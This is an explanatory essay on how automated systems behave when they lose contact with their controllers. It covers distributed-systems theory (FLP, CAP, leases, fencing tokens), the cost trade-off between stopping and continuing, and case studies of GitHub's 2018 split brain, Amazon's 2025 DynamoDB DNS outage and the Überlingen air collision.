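# Conflicting authority and the default of not acting when AI systems lose contact

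## Why a disconnected machine cannot know who is in charge

Warehouse robots, drones, driverless taxis, solar inverters, trading programs and, lately, software agents built on AI models all receive orders or permissions over a network. Their builders have to decide in advance who holds authority, the recognised right to command a system or approve its actions. They also have to choose a default action, which is what the system does when it lacks valid orders or reliable information. These choices matter mainly during a network partition, a failure that leaves parts of a system running but unable to exchange messages.

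Suppose a warehouse has one robot and two control servers, North and South, at opposite ends of the building. A cable joins the servers, and each can reach the robot by radio. North is in charge, and South is a standby programmed to take over if North fails. A forklift cuts the cable. After a set time without a signal from North, South takes command and sends the robot to bay 7. But North is still working and has just sent the robot to bay 3. Engineers call it split brain when two controllers each act as the only one in charge. GitHub, the code-hosting company, had a case of it in 2018. If the robot had instead driven behind steel racking that blocked both radio signals, it would have received no orders from either server.

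### What silence shows

South's takeover was not a programming error. South could not tell whether North had crashed, was frozen in a long internal task, or was healthy but behind a cut cable, because in each case no messages would arrive. If engineers could guarantee an upper limit on how long any reply takes, South could wait that long and then conclude that North had crashed. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* (2008), an introduction to the theory, explains that without such a limit, nobody can say whether a processor has crashed or is just taking a long time to respond.

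Real equipment rarely keeps delays within a fixed limit. Kleppmann (2016), a distributed-systems researcher, describes how a healthy program can freeze without warning. Routine memory clean-up has sometimes halted programs for several minutes, and a slow disk or a crowded processor can cause shorter pauses. Networks can stall too. In one incident at GitHub, some years before the 2018 one, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. A timeout is therefore "just a guess that something is wrong", and designers can only choose which mistake to risk. A five-second timeout makes South seize command every time North freezes for ten seconds, while a two-minute timeout leaves the robot without a controller for two minutes whenever North really has failed.

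A cleverer protocol does not remove the problem. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if message delays have no bound, any protocol for getting a group of processes to agree on a single yes-or-no value may run forever without deciding, even if only one process is faulty. Working systems get around this by using clocks only where errors are safe. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes the service that Google's programs used to choose a leader among servers. Its voting protocol stays correct regardless of timing and uses clocks only to make sure that a vote eventually finishes.

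A link that works some of the time is not much better than a dead one if both ends need certainty. Suppose the damaged cable passes some messages and drops others, and North wants to hand the robot over at exactly noon. North sends the proposal but must not let go until it receives an acknowledgement, since the proposal may never have arrived. South acknowledges, but must not start until it has evidence that the acknowledgement arrived, because otherwise North will still be in command at noon. So North acknowledges the acknowledgement, but then needs evidence that this message arrived too. Dahlin explains in lecture notes for an operating-systems course that no exchange of messages and retries can guarantee that both machines act together, even if every message happens to get through and no machine crashes.

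If an exchange of messages that might be lost could guarantee that two parties act together or not at all, there would be a shortest such exchange. The sender of its last message cannot tell whether that message arrives, so the sender acts either way. The receiver must therefore also act either way, or the sender would sometimes act alone. But then the last message is unnecessary and a shorter exchange would work, which contradicts the assumption. Computer scientists usually illustrate this with two generals who must attack at the same hour and whose messengers may be captured.

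Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, gave the puzzle a more general form. In their technical sense a machine knows a fact if the fact is true and the machine's own history (its starting information plus the events it has observed) establishes it. Write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. Common knowledge is the whole infinite series at once:

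Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and so on without end.

Each acknowledgement that arrives adds one level of knowledge about what the other side knows. Acting at the same instant requires infinitely many levels, which no finite number of messages can supply. Halpern and Moses show that common knowledge cannot be attained where delivery is not guaranteed. *Common knowledge revisited* applies this to the generals, explaining that if neither attacks when no message gets through, then any correct protocol guarantees that neither ever attacks. Similarly, a pair of servers that required the same certainty before a handover would never complete one.

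Over an unreliable link, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would also have been common knowledge without any communication. During a partition, the only common knowledge North and South have is therefore what somebody installed in both of them beforehand. Halpern and Moses give the example of information that designers insert into processors before the processors join the system. A rule such as "South never commands without permission from a majority" can be installed in the same way, which seems to be the best formal reason for settling authority in advance. Halpern and Moses also show that weaker goals, such as acting eventually or within a known interval, are attainable in many practical cases. A handover does not need simultaneity if it includes a deliberate gap of some seconds in which nobody commands the robot.

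### Refusing requests or giving contradictory answers

During a partition, when all messages between two groups of machines are lost, designers must choose between consistency and availability because no algorithm can guarantee both. Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, conjectured this, and Gilbert and Lynch proved it in 2002 in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. They showed that it holds even for the simplest possible service, a single stored value that clients can read and write. Consistency means that the service behaves as if one machine held the value and handled requests one at a time, so a read that starts after a write has finished returns the new value or a later one. Availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets a response.

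The proof needs only two servers, North and South. Suppose both store the robot's destination, initially bay 1. After the cable between them is cut, a client sends North a request to change the destination to bay 3. The availability requirement means North must complete this request. A second client then requests the destination from South, which must also answer. South has received exactly the messages it would have received if nobody had changed the destination, so it returns bay 1. That answer is wrong, and no extra programming in South could have made it right, because South had no evidence of the change. Either one of the servers refuses a request, or the two may give conflicting answers.

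Better clocks let a server detect a partition, but the theorem still applies. Gilbert and Lynch prove it again for servers whose timers all run at the same rate and whose messages either arrive within a known time or not at all. A server that gets no reply within one round trip plus processing time can conclude that a message has been lost, so it can limit its stale answers to periods when messages are being lost. Without timers, even this is impossible. In the warehouse, good clocks and a well-behaved network could let South detect that contact has failed, but not find out what North has been doing since.

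Engineers have often read more into the CAP theorem than it proves. Lecture notes from the University of Washington criticize the usual reading, which is to pick any two of three properties and then give up consistency. The notes also stress how specific the definitions are. Availability, for instance, requires an answer from every working machine. If two of three servers keep answering and the third refuses, the system is unavailable by that definition, though most of its users might notice nothing. The theorem therefore allows part of a system to keep running during a partition, but somebody has to decide which part will halt.

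### Majorities, leases and fencing tokens

The usual way to decide is by vote. A quorum is the number of members, usually a majority, that must agree before a decision counts. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, because each contains more than half the group. If that member votes for only one leader at a time, two leaders cannot both win. Two servers are too few for this to help, because a majority of two is two, and neither server can reach that alone when the cable between them is cut. The warehouse needs a third voter. If the third is on South's side of the cut, South can win with two votes out of three, while North has only one and must give way. Chubby typically has five voting servers and needs three of them running. If a bad failure splits five servers into groups of two, two and one, no group has a majority, and there is no leader until some of the links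 return.

Any two majorities share at least one member, but this prevents conflicting decisions only if the shared member still has a record of its first vote. Kleppmann shows how this can fail in Redlock, a scheme that grants a lock to whichever client gets votes from most of five servers running the database Redis. Suppose one client gets votes from servers 1, 2 and 3. If the clock on server 3 then jumps forward, its vote expires too early, and a second client can get votes from servers 3, 4 and 5 while the first still holds the lock. The same can happen if server 3 crashes before saving its vote to disk and then restarts.

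Even after a vote, North is cut off and cannot learn that South has won. Revocation, the withdrawal of a permission before it would have expired, needs a working link, which North no longer has. A lease avoids this problem because it is a permission that expires by itself unless its holder renews it. Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed leases, in *Leases*, for file servers whose clients keep local copies. In their example, a workstation takes a ten-second lease on a program file. If somebody installs a new version in the meantime, the server asks the workstation for approval, and if it cannot reach the workstation, it waits for the lease to run out. They contrast this with the Andrew file system, which in effect gave its clients permanent leases and relied on notifying them of changes. When a notification failed, the server went ahead anyway, and the cut-off client could go on using old data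 until its next check, up to ten minutes later.

Because nobody sends a message when a lease ends, both sides have to time it, and their clocks differ. Suppose the voters grant North a ten-second lease, and any clock may run up to 1% fast or slow. North counts from the moment it sent its request, which is the cautious starting point because the grant came later. In the worst case North's clock runs slow:

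- when it shows 10 seconds, 10 / 0.99 = 10.10 seconds have really passed;
- a voter whose clock runs fast counts 10.10 × 1.01 = 10.20 seconds over the same stretch.

The voters must therefore wait about 10.2 seconds on their own clocks before granting command to South. For a lease of length L and a clock error of at most d in either direction, the wait is L(1 + d)/(1 − d). With a one-hour lease and a 1% error, this adds about 73 seconds. Gray and Cheriton identify the same two dangerous errors, a fast clock at the grantor and a slow one at the holder. The opposite errors only make the holder give up early and generate extra traffic. The method requires only a known bound on the drift. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a guide to that scheme, gives 1 to 2% as the typical allowance, a range that includes the 1% used here.

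A short lease lets South take over quickly, but any break in contact longer than the lease takes command away from North even if North is healthy. Short leases seem to need only modest traffic. In the system that Gray and Cheriton analysed, a ten-second lease cut the server's checking traffic to a tenth of what it was with no lease. Chubby's leases are of similar length, 12 seconds by default at each renewal.

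A controller can calculate its remaining lease time correctly and still send an order after the lease expires. Suppose North checks its lease, finds half a second left, and freezes for a minute before sending the order. By the time North resumes and sends it, South is in command. As Kleppmann points out, checking later cannot prevent this, because a program can always freeze between the last check and the act. An order sent on time can also be delayed in the network. The remedy is a fencing token, an increasing number attached to commands so that a device can reject those from a replaced controller. In Kleppmann's example, the first holder has token 33 and its successor has 34. Once the storage server has processed a request with token 34, it rejects any request with token 33.

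The device has to make this check itself. If the robot's radio passes every well-formed order straight to the motors, the number on the order has no effect. The documentation of etcd, an open-source store for shared data, warns that a lease alone cannot protect a resource and that the resource must validate the tokens. Adding the check can be a small change, which Burrows puts at one extra number per request and one added test in the receiving server. For servers that could not check tokens, Chubby offered a waiting period of up to a minute before anyone else could claim a lock whose holder had disappeared. He calls this imperfect, and it works only if no order is more than a minute late.

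How much of this machinery a system needs is disputed. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who designed Redlock and writes as antirez (2016), answered Kleppmann's criticism. According to *The Redlock Algorithm*, the two still disagree about whether Redlock's timing checks are good enough under real conditions, but both accept that fencing tokens give a stronger guarantee where the resource can check them.

Tokens have a limitation that matters more for robots than for files. A robot that has never received an order numbered 34 will go on accepting orders numbered 33. If only North's radio reaches the robot, it follows North, even though South has been properly elected and may be sending a second robot down the same aisle. The robots can collide even though neither receives contradictory orders. The first robot needs its own timer so that it stops accepting North's orders when North's lease expires. Third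 Bit's *Distributed Lock Manager*, a programming lesson, therefore combines voting, leases and tokens in a single system.

### Stop, hold and fallback

Suppose North's lease has expired, South is out of radio range, and the robot, as intended, has no controller. The half-tonne robot is still moving, so what happens next depends on its default action.

Stopping means ceasing to act, so the robot brakes where it is, perhaps across the main aisle. Holding means keeping the last command or value, so the robot carries on to bay 3 at its last speed. A fallback is a preset routine, such as lowering the load, creeping to a marked refuge using the robot's own sensors, and parking there. The safety of each option depends on something different, although designers often treat the three as degrees of caution, with stopping the most cautious. Stopping is safe only if the machine stops in a safe place.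 Holding is safe as long as conditions stay roughly as they were when the last order arrived. How well a fallback works depends on its designer's foresight and the machine's own sensors.

Data services face a milder form of the same choice between stopping and holding. Gilbert and Lynch describe systems that stop by returning no response when they cannot reach the rest of the network, and others that hold by returning the last value they received. Permission systems can also stop by refusing every action whose permission they cannot confirm, which engineers call fail-closed.

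A default of not acting can also have a time limit. When a program using Chubby cannot renew its lease, the Chubby software blocks the program's calls and warns it that its session is in "jeopardy", so that it can pause without shutting down. If contact returns within a grace period, 45 seconds by default, the program resumes with only a delay. If not, the calls return errors and the program must handle the loss of contact itself. This suits Chubby because a new leader usually takes over within seconds. Burrows mentions recent elections that took four and six seconds, and some that took as long as 30.

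### How sure a machine must be before it carries on

Whether stopping is the right default depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the chance that continuing is wrong, C the loss from wrongly continuing, and S the loss from wrongly stopping. Count the right choice as costing nothing. Continuing then has an expected loss of pC. Stopping is a mistake only when continuing would have been fine, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)S. Stopping is better when

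pC > (1 − p)S, that is, when p > S / (C + S).

If a collision does 100 units of harm and a needless stop does 1, the robot should stop when the chance that continuing is wrong exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If a needless stop also does 100 units of harm, the threshold rises to 100/200, or one half. The same robot, with the same sensors and doubts, should then continue whenever continuing is more likely right than wrong.

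Kleppmann asks programmers to draw a cruder version of this distinction before they choose a lock, by deciding whether they need it for efficiency or for correctness. If an efficiency lock fails, two machines do the same work and the bill rises by a few cents. If a correctness lock fails, the result may be a corrupted file or a patient who receives the wrong dose of a drug. According to Burrows, Google made a similar distinction before Chubby. Its systems chose their leader by improvised methods when duplicated work did no harm, and waited for a human operator when correctness was essential. A designer who will not accept contradictory records under any circumstances has in effect made C infinite, which lowers the threshold to zero, so the machine stops at the slightest doubt. This is often reasonable for a database that pauses for a few seconds, but it is a poor rule to copy into another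 machine without first considering S.

S grows with the length of the outage. Suppose a stationary robot causes 1 unit of loss a minute through late orders and blocked aisles, and C stays at 100.

| Length of the outage | S | Stop if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 minutes | 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 minutes | 100 | 50% |
| 300 minutes | 300 | 75% |

When the link fails, the robot doesn't know how long the outage will last (the table's first column), so designers have to work with the length they expect. Once the robot has stopped, S should count only the minutes still to come. Meanwhile, p rises as the robot's last order and its picture of the warehouse go stale. In the first second p may be well under 1%, and the robot should carry on. Twenty seconds later it may be 5%, and the robot should stop. If the outage then seems likely to last another hour, S is 60, the threshold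 is 60/160, or 37.5%, and moving off the aisle may be the better choice. The case for moving is stronger if the robot moves slowly. If C is 10 for a collision at walking pace and 100 for one at full speed, then even with S at 1 the threshold rises from 1% to 9%. A fallback often beats a plain stop because it lowers both C and S.

S also grows when machines that stop together make one another's situation worse. For example, other robots can drive around one parked robot but not around a hundred. Suppose each stopped robot loses 1 unit, plus 0.1 for every other robot that has stopped. With 100 robots, S is 10.9 for each and the threshold is just under 10%. With 1,000 robots, S is 100.9 and the threshold passes one half. If the losses were independent, the threshold would stay at 1% however many robots stopped, because the total loss from stopping and the total loss from wrongly continuing would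 grow in proportion. C could rise as well, since machines that run the same software may all continue wrongly for the same reason, so a designer has to estimate both.

Testing tends to miss what happens when many machines lose contact at once. A trial that disconnects one machine measures S for that machine alone, with staff nearby and the aisles otherwise clear. A partition disconnects every machine on the link at the same moment, and because they share the same default, they all stop together, as robotaxis have done in city traffic.

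## Two automated controllers acting at once: GitHub in 2018 and Amazon in 2025

An outage at GitHub closely resembles the case of the cut cable in the warehouse. At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, maintenance work on failing optical equipment broke the link between GitHub's main data centre, on the US East Coast, and its network hub there. The link came back after 43 seconds, but users had degraded service for 24 hours and 11 minutes, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018).

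In Amazon's outage of October 2025, two automated controllers again interfered with each other's work. The cause was a race between controllers, in which the result depended on which program finished a step first, rather than a network partition as at GitHub. None of the controllers in either case was a learned model, but AI products run on coordination software of this kind. Converge Digest listed SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, among more than 75 services that the 2025 outage affected.

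### How 43 seconds became a day

GitHub kept issues, pull requests and login records in several MySQL database clusters. Each cluster had one primary server, which accepted all changes (writes), and many replicas, which copied them a moment later. A program called Orchestrator watched the clusters and promoted a replica when a primary failed. Copies of Orchestrator ran in several data centres and elected a leader by majority vote. *MySQL High Availability at GitHub* (GitHub, 2018), published four months before the outage, explained that no single data centre held a majority of these copies, so a data centre cut off from the others could not elect the leader.

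The vote worked as designed. When the link failed, the Orchestrator leader in the main East Coast data centre stepped down. The copies on the West Coast and in a public cloud on the East Coast formed a majority and began promoting West Coast databases. Meanwhile, the old primaries kept accepting writes from applications in the same data centre. Once the link returned, those applications switched to the West Coast primaries, and each coast now held writes that the other lacked. One of the busiest clusters had 954 East Coast writes that had not reached the West Coast.

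GitHub's applications were still running on the East Coast, and many of them could not handle the delay of sending most of their database calls across the country. The engineers wanted to move the primary databases back, but by then the West Coast databases had taken more than 30 minutes of new writes. Switching back immediately would have discarded those writes, and the East Coast databases could not copy them because they held writes of their own that had never reached the West Coast. GitHub kept the West Coast data and rebuilt the East Coast copies, although this left the site unusable for many people.

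| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 October, 22:52 | The link fails; Orchestrator begins promoting West Coast databases |
| 23:02 | Engineers establish that many clusters are in an unexpected state |
| 23:19 | Engineers pause webhooks (automatic notices to other companies' systems) and the building of websites that GitHub hosts |
| 22 October, 06:51 | Several East Coast clusters are back from backup |
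| 11:12 | All primaries are on the East Coast again, but dozens of replicas are hours behind |
| 16:24 | The replicas have caught up |
| 23:03 | The backlog is clear |

Restoring took hours because the backups ran to several terabytes and were kept in a remote cloud store. GitHub tested the restore procedure every day but had never had to rebuild a whole cluster with it. As the workday began in Europe and then America, the replicas fell further behind, and users who read from one saw data that was hours old. More than five million webhook events and 80,000 website builds piled up. When processing resumed, the system dropped about 200,000 of the events because they had passed a built-in expiry time, and the engineers had to pause processing again to extend that time. The code, which GitHub stored separately, stayed available throughout, according to GitHub's *October 21 Incident Report*.

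Putting data integrity ahead of a fast recovery seems right here, since half an hour of users' work would have been hard to recreate and the degraded service was bound to end. The automatic promotion is harder to defend. If Orchestrator had waited five minutes before moving databases across the country, it would have added five minutes of outage if the data centre had really been lost, but avoided about 1,450 minutes of degraded service if the link was about to return. Even if a degraded minute is only a tenth as bad as a minute of full outage, C is 145 and S is 5, and waiting is better whenever the chance of a quick return exceeds 5/150, or about 3%. This calculation relies on hindsight, because GitHub had not seen an internal partition on this scale before and had no reason to put C at a whole day.

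### Why a correct vote was not enough

The vote settled which copy of Orchestrator could order a promotion, but it didn't stop the old primaries from accepting any write that reached them. GitHub had acknowledged in June that applications in an isolated data centre could still write to a primary there. Its engineers were working on a forced shutdown from inside the isolated site, but expected a short period of split brain even then. They considered the operational cost of avoiding split brain altogether "very high".

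The applications found the primary through local proxies, which looked up its name in a store at the same site. The stores shared no data with one another, and each relied on the local copy of Orchestrator for updates when a new primary was promoted. Those updates could not arrive during a partition, so the proxies in an isolated data centre would keep using the primary already listed in their store. In effect, GitHub had combined an election among the controllers with a default of keeping the existing primary at the proxies.

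A ten-second lease on each primary would have ended the overlap, provided that the West Coast waited for it to expire, but the writes from those ten seconds would still have existed on only one coast. A one-minute lease, renewed every few seconds, would have lasted longer than the break in the link, so no new primary would have been promoted. The old primaries would have sent their writes across when the link returned. But every real crash would have left a database without a primary for around a minute, compared with the 10 to 13 seconds that GitHub's failovers usually took.

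A fencing token would have helped little, because the cut-off databases could not receive the higher token number. Re-checking authority before each write would have helped only if the check had to reach a majority of sites, because a check of the local store alone would have returned the old answer.

To avoid stranded writes entirely, a database has to require a majority for each write as well as for each change of leader. GitHub's primaries waited for a replica to confirm each write, but they used replicas in the same data centre and could proceed after half a second without confirmation. Meta (2023) replaced a similar arrangement by building majority agreement into MySQL itself, so that a primary that loses contact with the majority cannot complete a write. Assessing its own work, Meta reported faster failover and write performance comparable to the old system's.

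Requiring a majority also protects a system only while all its machines use the same list of members. In October 2020, GitHub added new machines too quickly to a cluster running ZooKeeper, another coordination service (GitHub, 2020). This created a second leader and in effect a second cluster, without any network failure. The incident lasted two hours and 32 minutes.

After the 2018 outage, GitHub planned to reconfigure Orchestrator so that it could not promote primaries across regional boundaries. This removes the cross-country delay that caused most of the damage, but two sites within a region could still diverge. If the main region is ever truly lost, a person will presumably have to order the move to another. GitHub also put more effort into an existing project to serve users from several data centres at once, so that losing one would not matter, and decided to start causing failures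 deliberately to test its assumptions.

### Bringing two histories back together

A few months later, GitHub's database engineers released a tool for the situation they had faced. According to *Un-split brain MySQL via gh-mysql-rewind*, they had expected some divergence after a failover, but had not expected to have to return to the original data centre. To return, they needed to turn the old primaries into healthy copies of the new ones without waiting for backups.

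MySQL can label each transaction with a serial number and the identity of the server that first ran it. Suppose both coasts have the old primary's transactions 1 to 5,000 when the link breaks, and the old primary carries on to 5,042. Subtracting the new primary's list from the old primary's leaves 5,001 to 5,042, which are the stranded writes. The logs also record each changed row before and after the change, so the tool can undo the stranded writes in reverse order, deleting each row the old primary added and restoring each one it deleted. The tool then resets the old primary's transaction history to match, and the old primary can start copying from the new one.

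The tool cannot reverse changes to table structure, does not support some data types, and works on one server at a time. GitHub tests it continually by corrupting a spare replica in production, rewinding it, and checking that the data match exactly.

Rewinding makes two databases agree by discarding the writes of one, so somebody has to choose which. After an audit, the GitHub engineers chose by volume, accepting the loss of a few seconds of East Coast writes to keep the much longer West Coast record. In October GitHub had announced that it ultimately lost no user data. The two accounts seem compatible, because staff had saved the logs of the East Coast writes. They were sorting these into writes they could reapply automatically and writes they would have to raise with the user, and found that some users had already repeated the lost action themselves. Rewinding requires every write to have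 an exact opposite and a log that records it, and a webhook that another company's system has already acted on meets neither condition.

### Amazon's stale check

The Amazon outage began with DynamoDB, a database service that many of Amazon's other services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses. The addresses change constantly as Amazon adds equipment or steers traffic away from faults. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan specifying which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans to Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Each copy runs independently in its own zone so that updates continue if one fails.

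Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the plan applied before it. It then works through a list of names, updating each in turn. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how this went wrong on the night of 19 October 2025. With plan numbers added for illustration, the sequence was:

1. A slow Enactor takes plan 110, confirms that it is newer than the plan in force, and begins. It then gets held up on several names.
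2. The Planner keeps producing plans. A fast Enactor takes plan 145, applies it to every name, and starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
3. The slow Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main regional name and installs plan 110 over plan 145. Its check was correct when it made it, but is now long out of date.
4. The fast Enactor's clean-up deletes plan 110 because of its age, although plan 110 is now in force. Every address for the name disappears.

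From 11:48 PM Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB in Amazon's Northern Virginia region received no addresses and no DNS error, only a reply that looked like a successful lookup with zero answers. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained this in a conference talk. Kazuya posted a machine-made transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

Howard also explained that the delay came from competition for locks. An Enactor locked a name by writing its identity and an expiry time into a DNS record. If it failed to get the lock, it waited and tried again. The three Enactors normally failed about equally often, but this time one failed several times in a row and fell far behind.

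### Would the remedies have worked at Amazon?

Amazon's Enactors therefore already had something close to a lease, and it did not prevent the outage. The slow Enactor properly held the lock when it installed plan 110. The lock kept two Enactors from changing the same name at once, but it did not ensure that the holder's plan was current. Waiting for locks also made the check stale. In Kazuya's transcript, Howard describes the lock as a way to make the system easier to reason about, since its designers believed simultaneous updates were safe anyway.

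Using the plan number as a fencing token would probably have worked if the update itself had enforced it. Under the locking method, each batch of changes begins by deleting the lock record exactly as the Enactor last saw it, and Route 53 rejects the whole batch if anything has altered that record. A record holding the current plan number could work the same way. An Enactor would read the number, abandon the update if its own plan was older, and otherwise make the update conditional on the number staying the same. An operator who wanted to return to an earlier plan would have to reissue it under a new number.

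Checking again just before each update would almost certainly have caught a plan this old, but a small gap would remain unless the check and the update formed a single indivisible step. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, tested this with software that tries every possible order of events. With one Planner and two Enactors, it found a sequence in which the slower Enactor installs plan 3 after the faster one has applied plan 4, and the faster one's clean-up then deletes plan 3. Making the steps indivisible fixed the problem. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) builds on his model and also finds the race when receiving, applying and cleaning up are three separate steps, but not when they are one. Younas had no access to Amazon's internal design, so the models support the logic of AWS's explanation but don't confirm its details.

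The most valuable re-check might have been one at the moment of deletion. The designers had accepted that an older plan might briefly replace a newer one, because an Enactor would soon install the next. The replacement led to an outage when the clean-up deleted a plan that was in use. Younas's model includes a rule that the active plan must never be deleted, and the sequence above breaks it.

Amazon had no formal model of this system before the outage. Its engineers built one afterwards and found that later incremental changes had introduced the race, which was absent from the original design (Surfing Complexity, *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident*, 2025). Proving the original design correct would therefore not have prevented the outage.

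### Why the automation could not repair the record

The next plan should have restored the addresses soon. But every update also saved a rollback record pointing to the previously active plan, so that an operator could return to it. Route 53 had to accept both changes or neither. There was no active plan for the rollback record to point to, so the Enactor's code failed to save it, which blocked the new plan too. Surfing Complexity counts five mechanisms, all added by Amazon to make the system more reliable, that combined to cause the outage: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record.

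The engineers' repair tools also depended on a working Enactor. One alarm pointed directly to the cause, but hundreds were firing, and Howard said, according to Kazuya's transcript, that his team needed 15 minutes to sort through them. By 12:38 AM they had traced the outage to DNS, and they restored the records by hand at 2:25 AM. Some customers waited up to 15 minutes more because their systems had stored the empty answer and kept using it.

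### Leases that expired together

Other services took until the afternoon to recover. heise's *AWS Outage* reported that Prime streaming and Amazon Music failed, and that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. The slow recovery was partly due to a system of leases in EC2, Amazon's service for renting computers. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes with a check that depends on DynamoDB. During the DNS failure, these leases gradually expired. Customers' existing machines kept running normally, but EC2 would not start new ones on a server without a lease.

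When DynamoDB returned, the management software tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming requests and restarted some of the management machines, and they restored the last leases at 5:28 AM, three hours after the original fault ended. Recovery was limited by how many leases the grantor could renew at once after every holder had lost contact, whereas designers choosing a lease length usually think about a single holder losing contact.

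A different default caused trouble later that morning. Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, remove any machine that fails a health check. Newly started machines, even healthy ones, were failing because their network settings had not yet arrived. The checking software kept removing machines and putting them back, and the extra work slowed the checks further. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the healthy machines returned to service. The removal rule is sensible when one machine fails, but here it removed working machines when capacity was already short.

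AWS also used holding as a deliberate safety measure. Once its engineers knew the race could happen in any region, they turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, so DNS kept its existing addresses. This was tolerable because DynamoDB adds capacity weeks or months before it needs it. According to Kazuya's transcript, the team had a validated fix on 22 October and had installed it in every region by 28 October. Amazon is also dividing DynamoDB into separate units, each with its own DNS management, so that one bad update cannot take down a region. AWS also promised to limit how much load balancer capacity failed health checks can remove, to test EC2 lease recovery at large scale, and to add an EC2 throttle that tightens as the queue grows.

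## The Überlingen collision and the rule for conflicting orders

Pilots can receive orders to avoid a collision from both a controller on the ground and a computer on board. On 1 July 2002, their orders conflicted above Überlingen, a town in southern Germany. A Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona hit a Boeing 757 freighter bound for Brussels, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. The US Federal Aviation Administration's page *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tupolev and two pilots on the Boeing.

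The cut-off databases in GitHub's split brain received no signal that a second controller had taken over, but the Tupolev's crew heard both orders and had about half a minute to choose between them.

### The last fifty seconds

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply by radio with their height, and it recalculates every second how soon each will reach its closest point. At cruising height it warns of traffic about 48 seconds before that point and orders a climb or descent at about 35 seconds. The pilots then have to switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves, starting within five seconds.

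This sequence comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air-accident investigation bureau. Both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds to impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
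| 21:34:56 | 36 | The Tupolev starts down; TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent"; the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
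| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's co-pilot, who had no official duty on this flight, pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second call interrupted them, and the BFU concluded that it reinforced the two pilots' decision to descend.

The BFU found that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, and that the first TCAS orders would have prevented it if both crews had followed them. A rough calculation shows how much separation is lost when only one crew follows TCAS. TCAS orders a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. With about 30 seconds left after the crews' reaction time, the aircraft gain some 1,500 feet of vertical separation if both crews obey. If one crew obeys and the other flies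 level, they gain 750 feet. If the other crew moves in the wrong direction at the same rate, they gain nothing, so manoeuvring against the order is worse than ignoring it and flying level.

Russia disputed how the BFU divided the blame. Its objections appear in the report's appendices, *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. It argued that the Tupolev's crew could not follow TCAS because they were already at 35,500 feet when the controller told them of traffic above them, at 36,000. That warning might have made them hesitate to climb later, but the recorded data show the Tupolev was still close to 36,000 feet when TCAS ordered it to climb. Russia also argued that the Boeing's pilots could have avoided the collision because they were on the same frequency and could hear the controller telling the Tupolev to descend. That would have required them to abandon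 their own TCAS order and guess that the other crew was disobeying theirs.

### What the controller could not see

The Zurich controller responsible for this part of German airspace did not know that TCAS had ordered anything. TCAS could send its orders to the ground automatically, but nobody had activated that link, so he depended on the crews to report them by radio. The Boeing's crew reported its order 23 seconds after receiving it, when the frequency was free. Both pilots began speaking at once, and the rest of the message overlapped with another aircraft's call on a second frequency. According to the BFU's analysis, his radar did not clearly show the Boeing's descent until 21:35:24, although another passage gives 21:35:12. *Final Report*, a later re-analysis of the investigation, found some minor inconsistencies in the English version of the BFU's report.

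An automatic link would not have stopped his first instruction, which ended just as TCAS issued its orders. It might have stopped the second, seven seconds later, if the message had arrived in time and he had noticed it.

The controller's colleague was resting, a night-time practice that managers had tolerated for years, so he had to divide his attention between two desks, with two radar screens and two frequencies. He was also trying to telephone an airport about a late arrival. Technicians were reorganising the control sectors that night and had put the radar system into a fallback mode, which disabled the visual conflict alert. This alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, but nobody had told him it was off, and nothing on his screen showed it. An audible alert sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it. To keep the aircraft properly separated,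 he would have had to send the Tupolev down a full minute earlier.

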